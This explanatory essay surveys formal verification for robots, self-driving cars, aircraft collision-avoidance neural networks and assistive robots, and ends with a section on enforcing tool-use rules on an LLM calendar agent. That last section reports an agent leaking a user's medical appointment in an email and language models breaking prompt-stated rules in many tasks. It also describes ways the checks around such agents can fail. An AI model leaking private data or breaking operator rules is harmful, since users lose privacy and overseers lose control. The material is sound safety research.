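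The monitor compares the values from before and after the controller ran and checks whether the model allows the change. For the passively safe robot, the controller must have ordered full braking, kept a stopped robot still, or ordered acceleration within the robot's limits and with enough distance to the nearest obstacle. The robot in the earlier example needs 1.7 metres of clearance before it may accelerate. If its software orders acceleration with someone 1.6 metres away, the monitor rejects the order and the robot brakes, which is still safe at that distance. Nobody has to verify the software that gave the order, even if it is a neural network.

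ModelPlex can also check the model's assumptions. If someone approaches at 3 metres per second when the proof assumed at most 1, or the robot slows less than its brakes should make it, the measurements no longer fit the model and the robot can start an emergency stop. This is much weaker protection than rejecting a bad command, because the monitor can detect the mismatch only after it has happened, and by then the robot may be too close to stop. The monitor also relies on the robot's sensors, so it can't react to a person they miss.

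City traffic is harder to cover with a single formula. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that there are too many traffic situations to verify in advance, even if engineers group similar ones together. They have the car verify each planned trajectory while it drives. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already tried this on a real car at Carnegie Mellon.

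The verifier calculates everywhere that other road users could reach over the next few seconds. It then checks that the car's planned path, with an allowance for sensor errors and disturbances, never overlaps with those areas. It also looks for a fallback manoeuvre that would bring the car from the planned path to a safe stop. The car follows the new plan only if it passes these checks. Otherwise, the car carries out the fallback that the verifier found in the previous round. The reasoning is the same as for the robot and the wall, with "the car has a verified way to stop" as the invariant.

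A pedestrian could step into the road at any moment, and a car that allowed for every such possibility would hardly move. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) therefore aim for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. They tested the method on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car drove only safe trajectories even when its planner ignored other road users, which is strong evidence that the verifier doesn't depend on a good planner. Althoff said the simulations also showed no loss of driving performance (Technical University of Munich, 2020).

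The study concludes that the method could drastically reduce the number of accidents. This is hard to judge because many crashes involve someone breaking a rule. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and a verifier based on the assumption that pedestrians would stay off that stretch of road would have approved a path that hit her. The car would have to drop the assumption as soon as it detected her stepping off the kerb, and would then have only the remaining distance to stop. Benjamin Heydecker, a professor of transport studies quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, likewise limited the guarantee to "certain specified road and traffic environments".

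### Newer tools, up to 2026

Differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera, is still actively used. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024) makes it available inside PVS, a general-purpose theorem prover, so engineers can combine proofs about motion with other mathematics. Simple proofs now take little effort. In one example from *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, a 2025 competition report by Mitsch et al., a vehicle must never drive backwards, and the entire proof script is the word "auto".

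Precise equations are less convenient for deciding whether to overtake or which lane to use. For such decisions, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, divide the motorway into a grid and return to model checking. Their logic adds "front", "back", "left" and "right" to the usual "next" and "until", and gives each vehicle a name. An engineer can write, for example, that another car always stays in the cell ahead of one's own. The model checker searches for sequences of moves that satisfy such formulas. They test it on following, overtaking, crossing an intersection and driving in a convoy.

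The search grows quickly with the size of the grid. Two improved algorithms run exponentially faster than the basic one, but Tulcan and colleagues recommend them for work done in advance, such as generating test cases, not for use in a moving car. A grid also does not show the quantities that matter most for following distance. One empty cell between two cars might be ample at 5 metres per second and far too little at 30. Tulcan and colleagues suggest using the grid to find a plan and differential dynamic logic to prove that the car's controller can carry it out safely.

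## Aircraft collision avoidance by neural network

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its design dates from the late 1970s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing a replacement, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), to cope with busier skies and unmanned aircraft. Engineers based TCAS on the geometry of flight paths, but for ACAS X they had a computer work out the best advice for every situation. ACAS X therefore has no short rule to prove like the one for the ground robot's stopping distance.

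### From probabilities to a table

The designers started with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next situation, given the present situation and the advice. It includes the chances that either aircraft will climb, descend or turn. As Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) explain in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, the computer then looks for the advice that makes a near mid-air collision least likely. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. As a lower priority, the computer also limits the number of alerts, because they disrupt the flight.

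The computer works backwards from the end of the encounter. One second before a collision, every advisory scores very badly. Two seconds before, the computer scores each advisory by how likely it is to lead to such a situation, and it repeats this step back to the start of the encounter. The resulting table has a score for every advisory in millions of situations. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest entries and normally issues the advisory with the best score.

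### Safe regions

Nobody can prove that ACAS X always prevents a collision, because some collisions are already unavoidable by the time it could act. Jeannin and colleagues instead identified the positions of the other aircraft, the intruder, for which a given advisory is safe.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates upward at a quarter of g, the aircraft reaches that rate in 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. Climbing the other 61 feet needed for 100 feet of vertical separation takes another 2.4 seconds. The advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 4,950 feet away, which allows for 5.6 seconds of closing plus the 500-foot horizontal margin.

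Pilots need time to react, so the model includes a delay during which the pilot can accelerate in any way, up to a third of the acceleration of gravity. In the worst case, the aircraft accelerates downward throughout a three-second delay and doesn't get 100 feet above the intruder until the seventeenth second. This increases the safe distance to about 14,150 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that an advisory issued inside its safe region never leads to a near collision, provided the aircraft behave as the model assumes. The direct definition of a safe region refers to every future moment, which makes it awkward to check against a huge table. They worked out the boundary by hand as a series of parabolas and straight lines, so that checking a table entry takes only simple arithmetic, and proved that this description matches the direct definition.

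The check covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a three-second delay, 97.7 per cent were "safe or unresolvable". The other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where a different advisory would have been safer. The 97.7 per cent combines good advice with positions in which no advice would help, so it is not a safety score. The 2.3 per cent cannot be read as a failure rate, because every grid point counts equally, however rare the situation, and the points are closer together where the danger is greater.

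In one counterexample, the intruder is 1,200 feet above the pilot's own aircraft and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft is climbing at the same rate. Without any advice, the two would pass through the same altitude well before they met. The table's advice is "Do not climb", so the pilot levels off and the intruder descends onto the aircraft about 20 seconds later. The cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving.

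Many of the 15 billion are probably false alarms, because the model assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, while ACAS X can correct its advisory a second later. A longer version of the work, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), considers follow-up advisories. The proof is too optimistic in other ways, because it assumes perfect measurements and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer criticise the straight-line assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*.

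A table with no counterexamples at its grid points could still give unsafe advice between them. Interpolation can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a cell even if it is not the best at any corner.

### Compressing the table

The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns. Its table for turns scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no action needed), and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report that this table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores changed smoothly reduced it to about 2 gigabytes. That was still too large for older certified hardware, which needed a table under about 120 megabytes, and certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained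 a neural network to imitate the table, and the network took up only 2.4 megabytes.

The two best advisories often have similar scores, so a small error in the network's scores can swap them. A network trained only to minimise squared error reproduced the table's turning advice 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change which advisory came first raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures, partly because it smoothed out the effects of the grid. But because the network sometimes gives different advice from the table, a proof about the table does not cover the network.

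### Splitting cases with Reluplex

A later prototype replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, each with 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs) in six layers. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually plus a constant. It outputs the sum if this is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. Fixing the state of every unit would reduce the network to linear equations, which computers solve easily, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states.

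Reluplex, a verifier that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Reluplex*, avoids going through most of them. The principle can be illustrated with one input *x*, two units *p* and *q*, and one output *y*:

*p* = max(0, *x*), *q* = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *p* + *q*

An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Looking at the units separately doesn't settle it, because each can output up to 1, which would seem to allow *y* to reach 2. The verifier therefore splits on the state of *p*:

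- If *p* is on, then *x* is positive and *p* = *x*. This makes −*x* negative, so *q* is 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *p* is off, then *x* is zero or negative and *p* = 0. This makes *q* = −*x*, so *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. One split was enough because it also determined the state of *q*. If the engineer had required *y* to stay below 0.8, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.9.

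While Reluplex searches for a counterexample, it lets a unit's output temporarily differ from the value its input requires, then corrects the mismatch. It splits on a unit only after correcting that unit five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often sufficient to determine all the others.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks, including the following:

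| Situation | Required of the network | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never advises "clear of conflict" | Held in all 42 networks checked for each |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Gives "clear of conflict" a score within a set limit | Held in 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Never ranks "clear of conflict" last | Held in 1 network, violated in 35 |
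| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Advises a strong right turn | Held in the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated in the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation | Never advises a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network checked |

The 41 proofs about the score limit took about 110 hours of computing. The 35 violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The property was therefore wrong, and the networks needed no change. The violation after "weak left" was a real fault. The network's output did not match the table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

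### Verification in 2026

These questions are now easy for the best verifiers. At the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers, three programs settled all 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, each within a 116-second limit. The property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47. The competition report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), attributes the best results to programs that use graphics chips to calculate bounds on each unit's output and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. One of the three programs, Vibecheck, which two researchers had Anthropic's Claude write over two months, came second overall.

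Image networks are still difficult to verify. The best program settled 160 of 200 questions about classifiers with about 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. It settled 38 of 60 questions about networks trained to be easier to verify, though many of those questions were chosen for their difficulty.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Some disagreements come from rounding, because an input that barely violates a property on one computer may satisfy it on another. Katz and colleagues had already warned that Reluplex's answers could be wrong because of rounding. The competition's organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, and a safety engineer should want such proofs before relying on a verifier for an aircraft.

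### From one answer to a whole flight

All 186 questions concern a single answer from a network, but an aircraft receives a series of answers, and each changes the situation in which the network gives the next. Suppose a network facing an intruder directly ahead advises a strong left turn, then a strong right turn a second later, and keeps alternating. It never advises "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the first property in the table, but the aircraft flies more or less straight into the intruder. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) puts the number of verified ACAS Xu properties at about 50 and lists the cumulative effect of many decisions as a remaining challenge.

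One solution is to simulate the network and aircraft together and calculate everywhere they could go, but this usually covers only seconds of flight. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit by connecting the network to a hybrid-system proof. Their method can be illustrated with a cruise control:

1. An engineer proves that a car stays safe forever if its controller chooses only permitted accelerations. The proof rests on an invariant, such as "the car still has room to stop".
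2. ModelPlex turns the proof into a formula for the permitted choices, the same kind of formula that a runtime monitor checks while a robot drives.
3. A verifier proves in advance that the network makes a permitted choice in every situation where the invariant holds.

Each of the network's answers then preserves the invariant, so the single-answer property guarantees safety for a drive of any length.

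The third step is difficult because stopping distance depends on the square of speed, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight lines, divide the possible inputs into regions, and check each region. They test any counterexample against the exact formula to see whether the approximation caused it. In their aircraft example, their way of dividing the problem produced about 19,000 separate questions, whereas a simple one could have produced 39 trillion.

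They applied this to eight networks of 270 units each that advise climbs and descents, using the safe regions from Jeannin and colleagues and considering only intruders in level flight. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, but the other six were not. In one case, the network reverses a pilot's instruction from a climb to a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The method mapped between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions for each of the six networks, which engineers could use to retrain them or to decide when a backup should take over.

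The two safe results are limited in scope. When Teuber and colleagues allowed intruders to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks. Like earlier work, the analysis also left out "clear of conflict". In STPA's terms, it covered commands that are unsafe when given but not those that are unsafe when withheld. This omission is serious because Jeannin and colleagues found positions in which giving no advice caused the danger.

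The same method exposed a problem that ordinary testing had missed. A network trained to steer an airship in the wind performed very well on average, but it was provably unsafe in large parts of its range because of unlikely gusts.

### Pedestrians and pixels

ACAS Xu's networks each receive five numbers, such as the intruder's distance and speed, so an engineer can express "directly ahead" as a range of angles. A car's camera supplies thousands or millions of brightness values, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images containing a pedestrian. A car with such a formula wouldn't need a neural network to recognise people. Without one, engineers can't express "if there is a pedestrian, the network reports one" in a form that a verifier can check, however fast the verifier is.

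Researchers prove other properties instead, most often robustness. They take a labelled image and prove that no change to its pixels, up to a fixed size, alters the network's answer. The competition report includes results for networks trained to be robust on small photographs of ten kinds of object. One network classified 84 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the verifier proved that 66 per cent would still be classified correctly if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

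Such proofs help against someone who slightly alters an image to fool the network. They are much less useful for a car, because a pedestrian who puts on a dark coat changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps. The proofs also start from images that people have already labelled, while a car's camera records new, unlabelled ones on the road.

Some of the competition's other tests are closer to physical events. One checks whether an indoor robot would still recognise an object after its camera moved a tiny distance, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers that distance in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Another test checks whether at least one of a simplified object detector's boxes still identifies the same object when the pixels change.

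A more promising test joins two networks. The first generates a picture of the road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can then work with distance instead of pixels, and check that the estimate stays close to the true value. The leading programs settled 20 of the 21 questions, and the property held in only eight. Even a successful proof covers only the pictures that the first network can generate from the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, which may not include a pedestrian in heavy rain.

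An engineer who proves that a braking rule is safe for a car with cameras therefore still has to assume that the perception software identifies people correctly and in time. Uber's software in Tempe would have violated that assumption. The engineer has to estimate by testing how often the software fails.

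## Robots that physically assist patients

A robot that holds up a patient or pulls a sleeve over someone's arm has to touch the person, so it can't stay safe by keeping its distance. Stopping may not be safe either, although the proofs for mobile robots relied on braking always being available. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, point out that robot safety standards generally treat contact as a hazard and often recommend emergency stops. An emergency stop could hurt someone whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance. They found no standard with guidance on tasks in which contact is the purpose.

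The patient also appears twice in the control structure. She is a controller because she can refuse a movement or tell the robot to stop. Her body is part of the process the robot controls, and it can slump or flinch regardless of what she intends.

### Support during a breast X-ray

Some people can't hold the positions that a breast X-ray requires, and staff can't hold them in place because of the radiation. MammoBot, a prototype at the University of York, supports the patient with two robotic arms placed under her arms. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed MammoBot's hazards before any clinical use. They worked with radiographers, engineers and representatives of people with spinal injuries to divide the procedure into eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient.

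They drew the order of these stages instead of a control structure, but their description of the system supplies one:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographer | Approves planned movements, adjusts the arms remotely, triggers the X-ray, stops the robot | The robot's display, the images, what the patient says and does |
| Patient | Agrees to continue, says "stop" | The pressure of the arms, spoken instructions |
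| Robot's software | Moves the arms, makes them stiffer or looser | Thermal cameras that track posture, force sensors in the wrists |

Stefanakos and colleagues used STPA only for the radiographer and the patient. For the robot they used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). A SHARD analyst takes each step of a process and asks what would happen if the system left it out, did it when it shouldn't, did it early or late, or used a wrong value. The STPA found 35 unsafe control actions, of which they rated 19 as high hazards. The SHARD results fit the same format, as in the first row here:

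| Controller | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | It releases the patient while she still relies on its arms | It must release her only when she is stable and its own motion is complete |
| Radiographer | The radiographer triggers the X-ray before the patient's posture is stable | The X-ray must stay locked until her posture is stable, the arms are still, she has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed |
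| Patient | She does not signal that she is in distress | The robot must give her a way to stop it that takes little effort |

The constraints in the last two rows apply to the machine, although humans perform the unsafe actions. This is sensible, because nobody can require a frightened patient to speak up. Training wouldn't help much either, since a patient may encounter the robot only once every three years.

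The analysis tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. Several are still too vague to check. For example, the robot must wait for a "minimum stabilisation period" after the patient changes position, but the requirement doesn't give its length. Stefanakos and colleagues present the list as a starting point for verification and testing, which they haven't yet done.

### When stopping is the hazard

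Two of the requirements can conflict with the constraint on releasing the patient. After a fault or an interruption, the robot must move to a low-force, low-rigidity posture. If it detects discomfort, it must loosen its arms automatically. If the patient is leaning on the arms when they start to hurt her, the robot must loosen them to relieve the pain, but the constraint prohibits this because she could lose her balance. Thomas's consistency check finds this kind of conflict in a table of contexts. Splitting the analysis into SHARD for the robot and STPA for the people probably made the conflict harder to notice.

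"Stop" could mean at least three things for this robot, and each is dangerous in some situation:

| Response | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Hold still | The arms are pressing on her painfully |
| Loosen the arms | She needs them to stay upright |
| Cut the power | Either of the above, depending on whether the arms lock or go limp |

MammoBot's ordinary stop prevents further movement, while its emergency stop disables the motors. Stefanakos and colleagues recognise that the arms can be too loose or too rigid and recommend defining a safe range, but they give no values. A usable constraint would set both a minimum and a maximum supporting force, and enforce both until a carer has taken the patient's weight.

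Before replacing an unsafe command, a runtime monitor for MammoBot would have to determine from the force sensors how much of the patient's weight the arms were carrying. The right replacement would depend on that load, so the monitor couldn't simply command braking, as a ground robot's does.

### From English to logic with FRET

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues studied a two-armed robot that helps people put on a jacket or a surgical gown. They used SHARD to find 105 hazards in the robot's behaviour and STPA to find 41 in the user's. Other researchers later derived 146 requirements from this analysis. That number equals the total number of hazards, so most of the requirements probably come from SHARD. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated all 146 into logic.

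They used NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). An engineer writes each requirement in FRETISH, a restricted form of English with a fixed order. Every sentence names a component and the response it must produce. It can also include an operating mode, a triggering condition, a probability and a time limit. FRET then generates the temporal logic. One requirement goes through these stages:

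| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| English | The robot shall detect loss of user tracking and immediately stop robot motion |
| FRETISH | Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped |
| Logic, with shorter names | G ((not lost and X lost) → X stopped) and (lost → stopped) |

X means "at the next step". If the robot is tracking the user at one step and has lost them at the next, the first part of the formula requires it to be stationary at that next step. The second part covers a robot that has already lost the user at the start.

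The formula is weaker than the English version because it applies only at the step when tracking is lost. A robot could stop for one step and then keep moving without knowing where the user is. Writing "whenever" instead of "upon" would fix this, because the robot would have to be stationary at every step without tracking. The requirement also isn't limited to a particular operating mode, so it applies even when the user has one arm in a sleeve, where a sudden stop could do harm.

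The team translated all 146 requirements into FRETISH. This produced 117 different sentences, because some requirements contained several duties and others expressed the same duty. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot.

That expert had to supply much of the missing meaning. In one requirement, "in a timely manner" became "within 30 seconds". In another, a "high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. A robot could meet the second requirement and still miss one potential collision in ten. FRET makes such numbers explicit, but engineers have to decide whether they are acceptable.

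The translation lost some of the requirements' meaning. One requirement was that the robot listen for the user's voice while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers only stopping the feedback. FRET also could not express that a "correct" value must be both valid and accurate.

FRET can check whether any system could satisfy all the requirements in a set. This check revealed a conflict in the robot's requirements. The robot had to confirm a risky or ambiguous command immediately, but had to use more than one means of communication before confirming an incomplete one, so it couldn't do both when a command was risky and incomplete. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a correction but don't report whether it removed every conflict.

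The check has large gaps. Parts of it timed out, and FRET ignores the probabilities in the ten requirements that have them. The team also checked each of six categories of requirements separately, so they could have missed a contradiction between a safety requirement and a communication requirement. Nobody has yet checked the robot's software against the formulas.

### One handover, three methods

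Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, tested a real robot that picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers examined this task with model checking, simulation, and an experiment in which ten volunteers each did ten handovers.

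| Method | Successful handovers at first | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 | 87.8% of 500 |
| Experiment | 88% of 100 | No change |

The initial disagreement between the formal model, the simulation and the experiment was useful. The formal model assumed that the robot never dropped the leg, and it allowed repeated sensor readings until all three sensors were correct. The simulated robot dropped the leg in a fifth of its runs, while the real one dropped it in only 3 of 100 separate trials. After the corrections, one of the 500 simulations also revealed a software crash that had not occurred in the experiment.

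The later agreement is much less impressive, because Webster and colleagues had put the failure rates from the experiment into the formal model and adjusted the simulator to match them. The model checker's result is four success rates multiplied together, 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998, and the first three come from the experiment. They report an average success rate of 87.9 per cent, plus or minus 0.1, but 100 handovers are compatible with a true rate from about 80 to 93 per cent. Any rate in that range misses the 95 per cent target they set for a factory and meets the 60 per cent target for a laboratory.

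Each method also had requirements it could not check. The robot was supposed to start at a restricted speed but did not in 20 of 98 experimental runs and 63 of 500 simulations. The formal model did not include speed, so the model checker could not have found this problem. The simulated robot never came within 10 centimetres of the simulated person, so the simulations could not test the speed limit that applies at that distance.

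The most worrying gap is that none of the three methods tested the requirement that the robot must not let go when the person isn't ready, for example because they are distracted. The volunteers were ready every time. The simulations seemed to cover the requirement in 53 runs, but the simulated person was ready in those too, and a sensor had failed to register it. Model checking gave a probability of 1 that the requirement holds, but the model assumed that the person always behaves correctly.

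### Can a proof include a person?

One objection to proofs about these robots is that nobody can write down how a person will behave. Webster and colleagues largely accept this, and think it extremely unlikely that a model like theirs will ever fully capture human behaviour. They reply that engineers still need some model of the person, even a crude one, and can change its probabilities to represent someone who is tired or bored. This is reasonable, but they set the probability of distraction to zero, and a result based on guessed probabilities is itself a guess.

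For many constraints, a better reply is to leave psychology out. The cruise control model let other drivers do anything, and a model of MammoBot could likewise let the patient move, keep still, speak or stay silent at every step. Nobody could then prove that the X-ray is never on while she is moving, because a search would find a run in which she flinches just after it starts. But an engineer could hope to prove two weaker constraints:

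- The X-ray never starts unless the sensors show a stable posture and still arms, the patient has agreed, and the radiographer has confirmed.
- If the sensors detect movement during the exposure, the X-ray stops within a fixed time.

Both could hold regardless of what the patient does or why. The proof would still depend on the sensors and on her having really agreed, which is doubtful if she misunderstood the question.

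This approach can't be used to prove that the robot will finish its task, because a person who might do anything might refuse to put an arm in the sleeve. Such a proof has to assume some cooperation. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating that cooperation during the task. Its model has ten states, such as "potential snag" and "task aborted", with probabilities for moving between them. When a garment snags, the robot can ask the user for help, try to free it alone, or give up.

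The robot updates the probabilities as it works, giving recent events more weight. For example, if the user keeps failing to free the sleeve, the robot lowers its estimate of the chance that the user will succeed. It then puts the estimates into formulas that a model checker has worked out in advance, and checks the results against limits, such as a less than 10 per cent chance of aborting the task. If a result breaks a limit, the robot can slow down, use less force or stop.

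This is a reasonable way to adapt to a particular person, but it gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof that covers every behaviour. A sleeve may snag only once or twice in a session, so the estimates will depend heavily on the starting values. Rafiq and colleagues evaluated the method on the model, not on people, and covered only snagging. One of their requirements is also too easy to meet. The robot must have at least a 90 per cent chance of eventually completing the task, but the model returns to the start after an abort, so a robot that aborted most attempts would still pass if it eventually succeeded.

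The model also penalizes every abort 5 points and a snag that gets worse undetected 10 points. An abort before the jacket touches the user therefore gets the same penalty as one that leaves them with an arm caught in the sleeve.

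## A calendar agent with checked tool use

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. In each round the model can request a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to work out what one such agent must not do, then checks rules for the agent by automatic search. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to the broader question of how people could lose control of AI systems.

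The agent in the study resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, which list the events in a calendar, update an event and send an email. In the main example, a user adds an "STD treatment appointment" at noon the next day, when the user already has a meeting with a colleague called Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. and the user agrees. The agent then discloses the appointment in its email about the change, even though nobody attacked the agent and every tool worked.

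### From losses to specifications

Doshi and colleagues start with the people the agent affects, list what each of them values, and invert each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely communication, so another is late news of a change. The analysts then ask what behaviour could cause each loss and write requirements to prevent it. Words such as "essential" and "promptly" are too vague for a program to test, so they refine each requirement into a specification:

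| | Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Emails about an event include only essential details, and no private information unless the user authorises it | Event details are private to anyone not attending, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data private to its recipient |
| Notification | After updating an event, the agent promptly notifies all other attendees | Each update is directly followed by one email to every attendee |

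This is a light version of STPA, with no control structure and no table of unsafe control actions. A table might have exposed a gap in the privacy specification, which restricts only emails even though updating an event can also disclose private information. The agent could write "moved because of STD treatment" in the meeting's description, where Bob would see it in his calendar. The notification specification has a gap too. If an update removes Bob from the meeting, he is no longer an attendee, so the agent doesn't have to tell him.

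### Labels that follow the data

The privacy specification is an information-flow rule. Such rules attach a label to each piece of data and make the label follow the data wherever it goes. A simple label for the calendar is the set of people who may see an event:

- medical appointment: {user}
- meeting: {user, Bob}

Text that draws on both events may go only to people in both sets:

{user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

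An email to Bob is allowed only if Bob is in the email's label, so this one is forbidden. Nobody has to judge whether the wording reveals anything. But once the model has read both events, anything it writes could draw on either, so strict tracking labels every later email {user}, even one that says only "Can we meet at 3?"

### Four kinds of rule

The study sorts the rules by what happens to a call:

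| Rule | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Denies the call | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a call | After an update, each attendee gets an email |
| Allowlist | Permits the call without asking | The first notification to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | An email would include private information |

Doshi and colleagues want to reserve confirmation prompts for decisions that could cause a real loss, because people who see too many start approving them out of habit.

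A separate program would enforce the rules by intercepting each call before it runs, much as a runtime monitor checks a ground robot's commands. Putting the rules in the model's prompt only makes compliance likely. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving three of the same researchers, tested this by putting an airline's rules in the prompt. In 20 per cent of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 still broke rules that a program could have enforced. The older GPT-4o did so in 52 per cent.

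### What Alloy checked

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches for counterexamples. Their model describes the agent's steps, tools and messages, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. The condition "private_leak" is true if private data reaches a tool that isn't authorised to receive it.

Without rules, the analyser quickly found counterexamples, such as private data ending up in an external email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none. It still found safe runs, including one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants without a leak, so the rules don't simply block every call.

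"No violation" is a weaker result here than it was for the delivery robot or the cruise control, where the search visited every reachable state. Alloy searches only up to a chosen size, called the scope. According to Alloy's *Syntax for check statements*, a check "for 5" considers at most five items of each main type, and the analyser is guaranteed to find any counterexample within that limit. The default limit is three. Doshi and colleagues don't report the scope they used.

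Suppose the program that enforces the rules saves memory by keeping labels for only the last ten tool results. The agent reads the medical appointment, makes ten other calls, and then emails Bob. By then the appointment has lost its label, so the email goes through. The shortest leak takes 12 calls, so a search of runs up to 11 calls long would miss it.

The usual defence of bounded checking is the small scope hypothesis, which Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* gives as "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked". This is plausible for the leak to Bob, which takes only three calls, but less so for bookkeeping errors. For some models, searching beyond a threshold size is unnecessary. Momtahan's *A Simple Small Model Theorem for Alloy* shows how to calculate this threshold for types of data that a system only takes in, copies, compares and passes on.

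Proving an invariant, like the one for the robot and the wall, would cover runs of any length. Here the invariant could be "nobody has received data they are not allowed to see, and all data in the context still has its label". The proof would fail for the program with ten labels at the step where it discards one. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) proves invariants about policies for agents that run shell commands. One such policy bans network access after the agent has read a sensitive file.

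Doshi and colleagues call their results preliminary. The rules existed only in the Alloy model, and the researchers left the policy engine, the program that would intercept real calls, to future work.

### A wrongly labelled appointment

One possible source of these labels is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools, which lets developers attach hints such as "read-only" to a tool. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. But in a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the hints as optional and warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Trust and sensitivity labels were then a draft proposal, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) does not list them among the July revision's changes.

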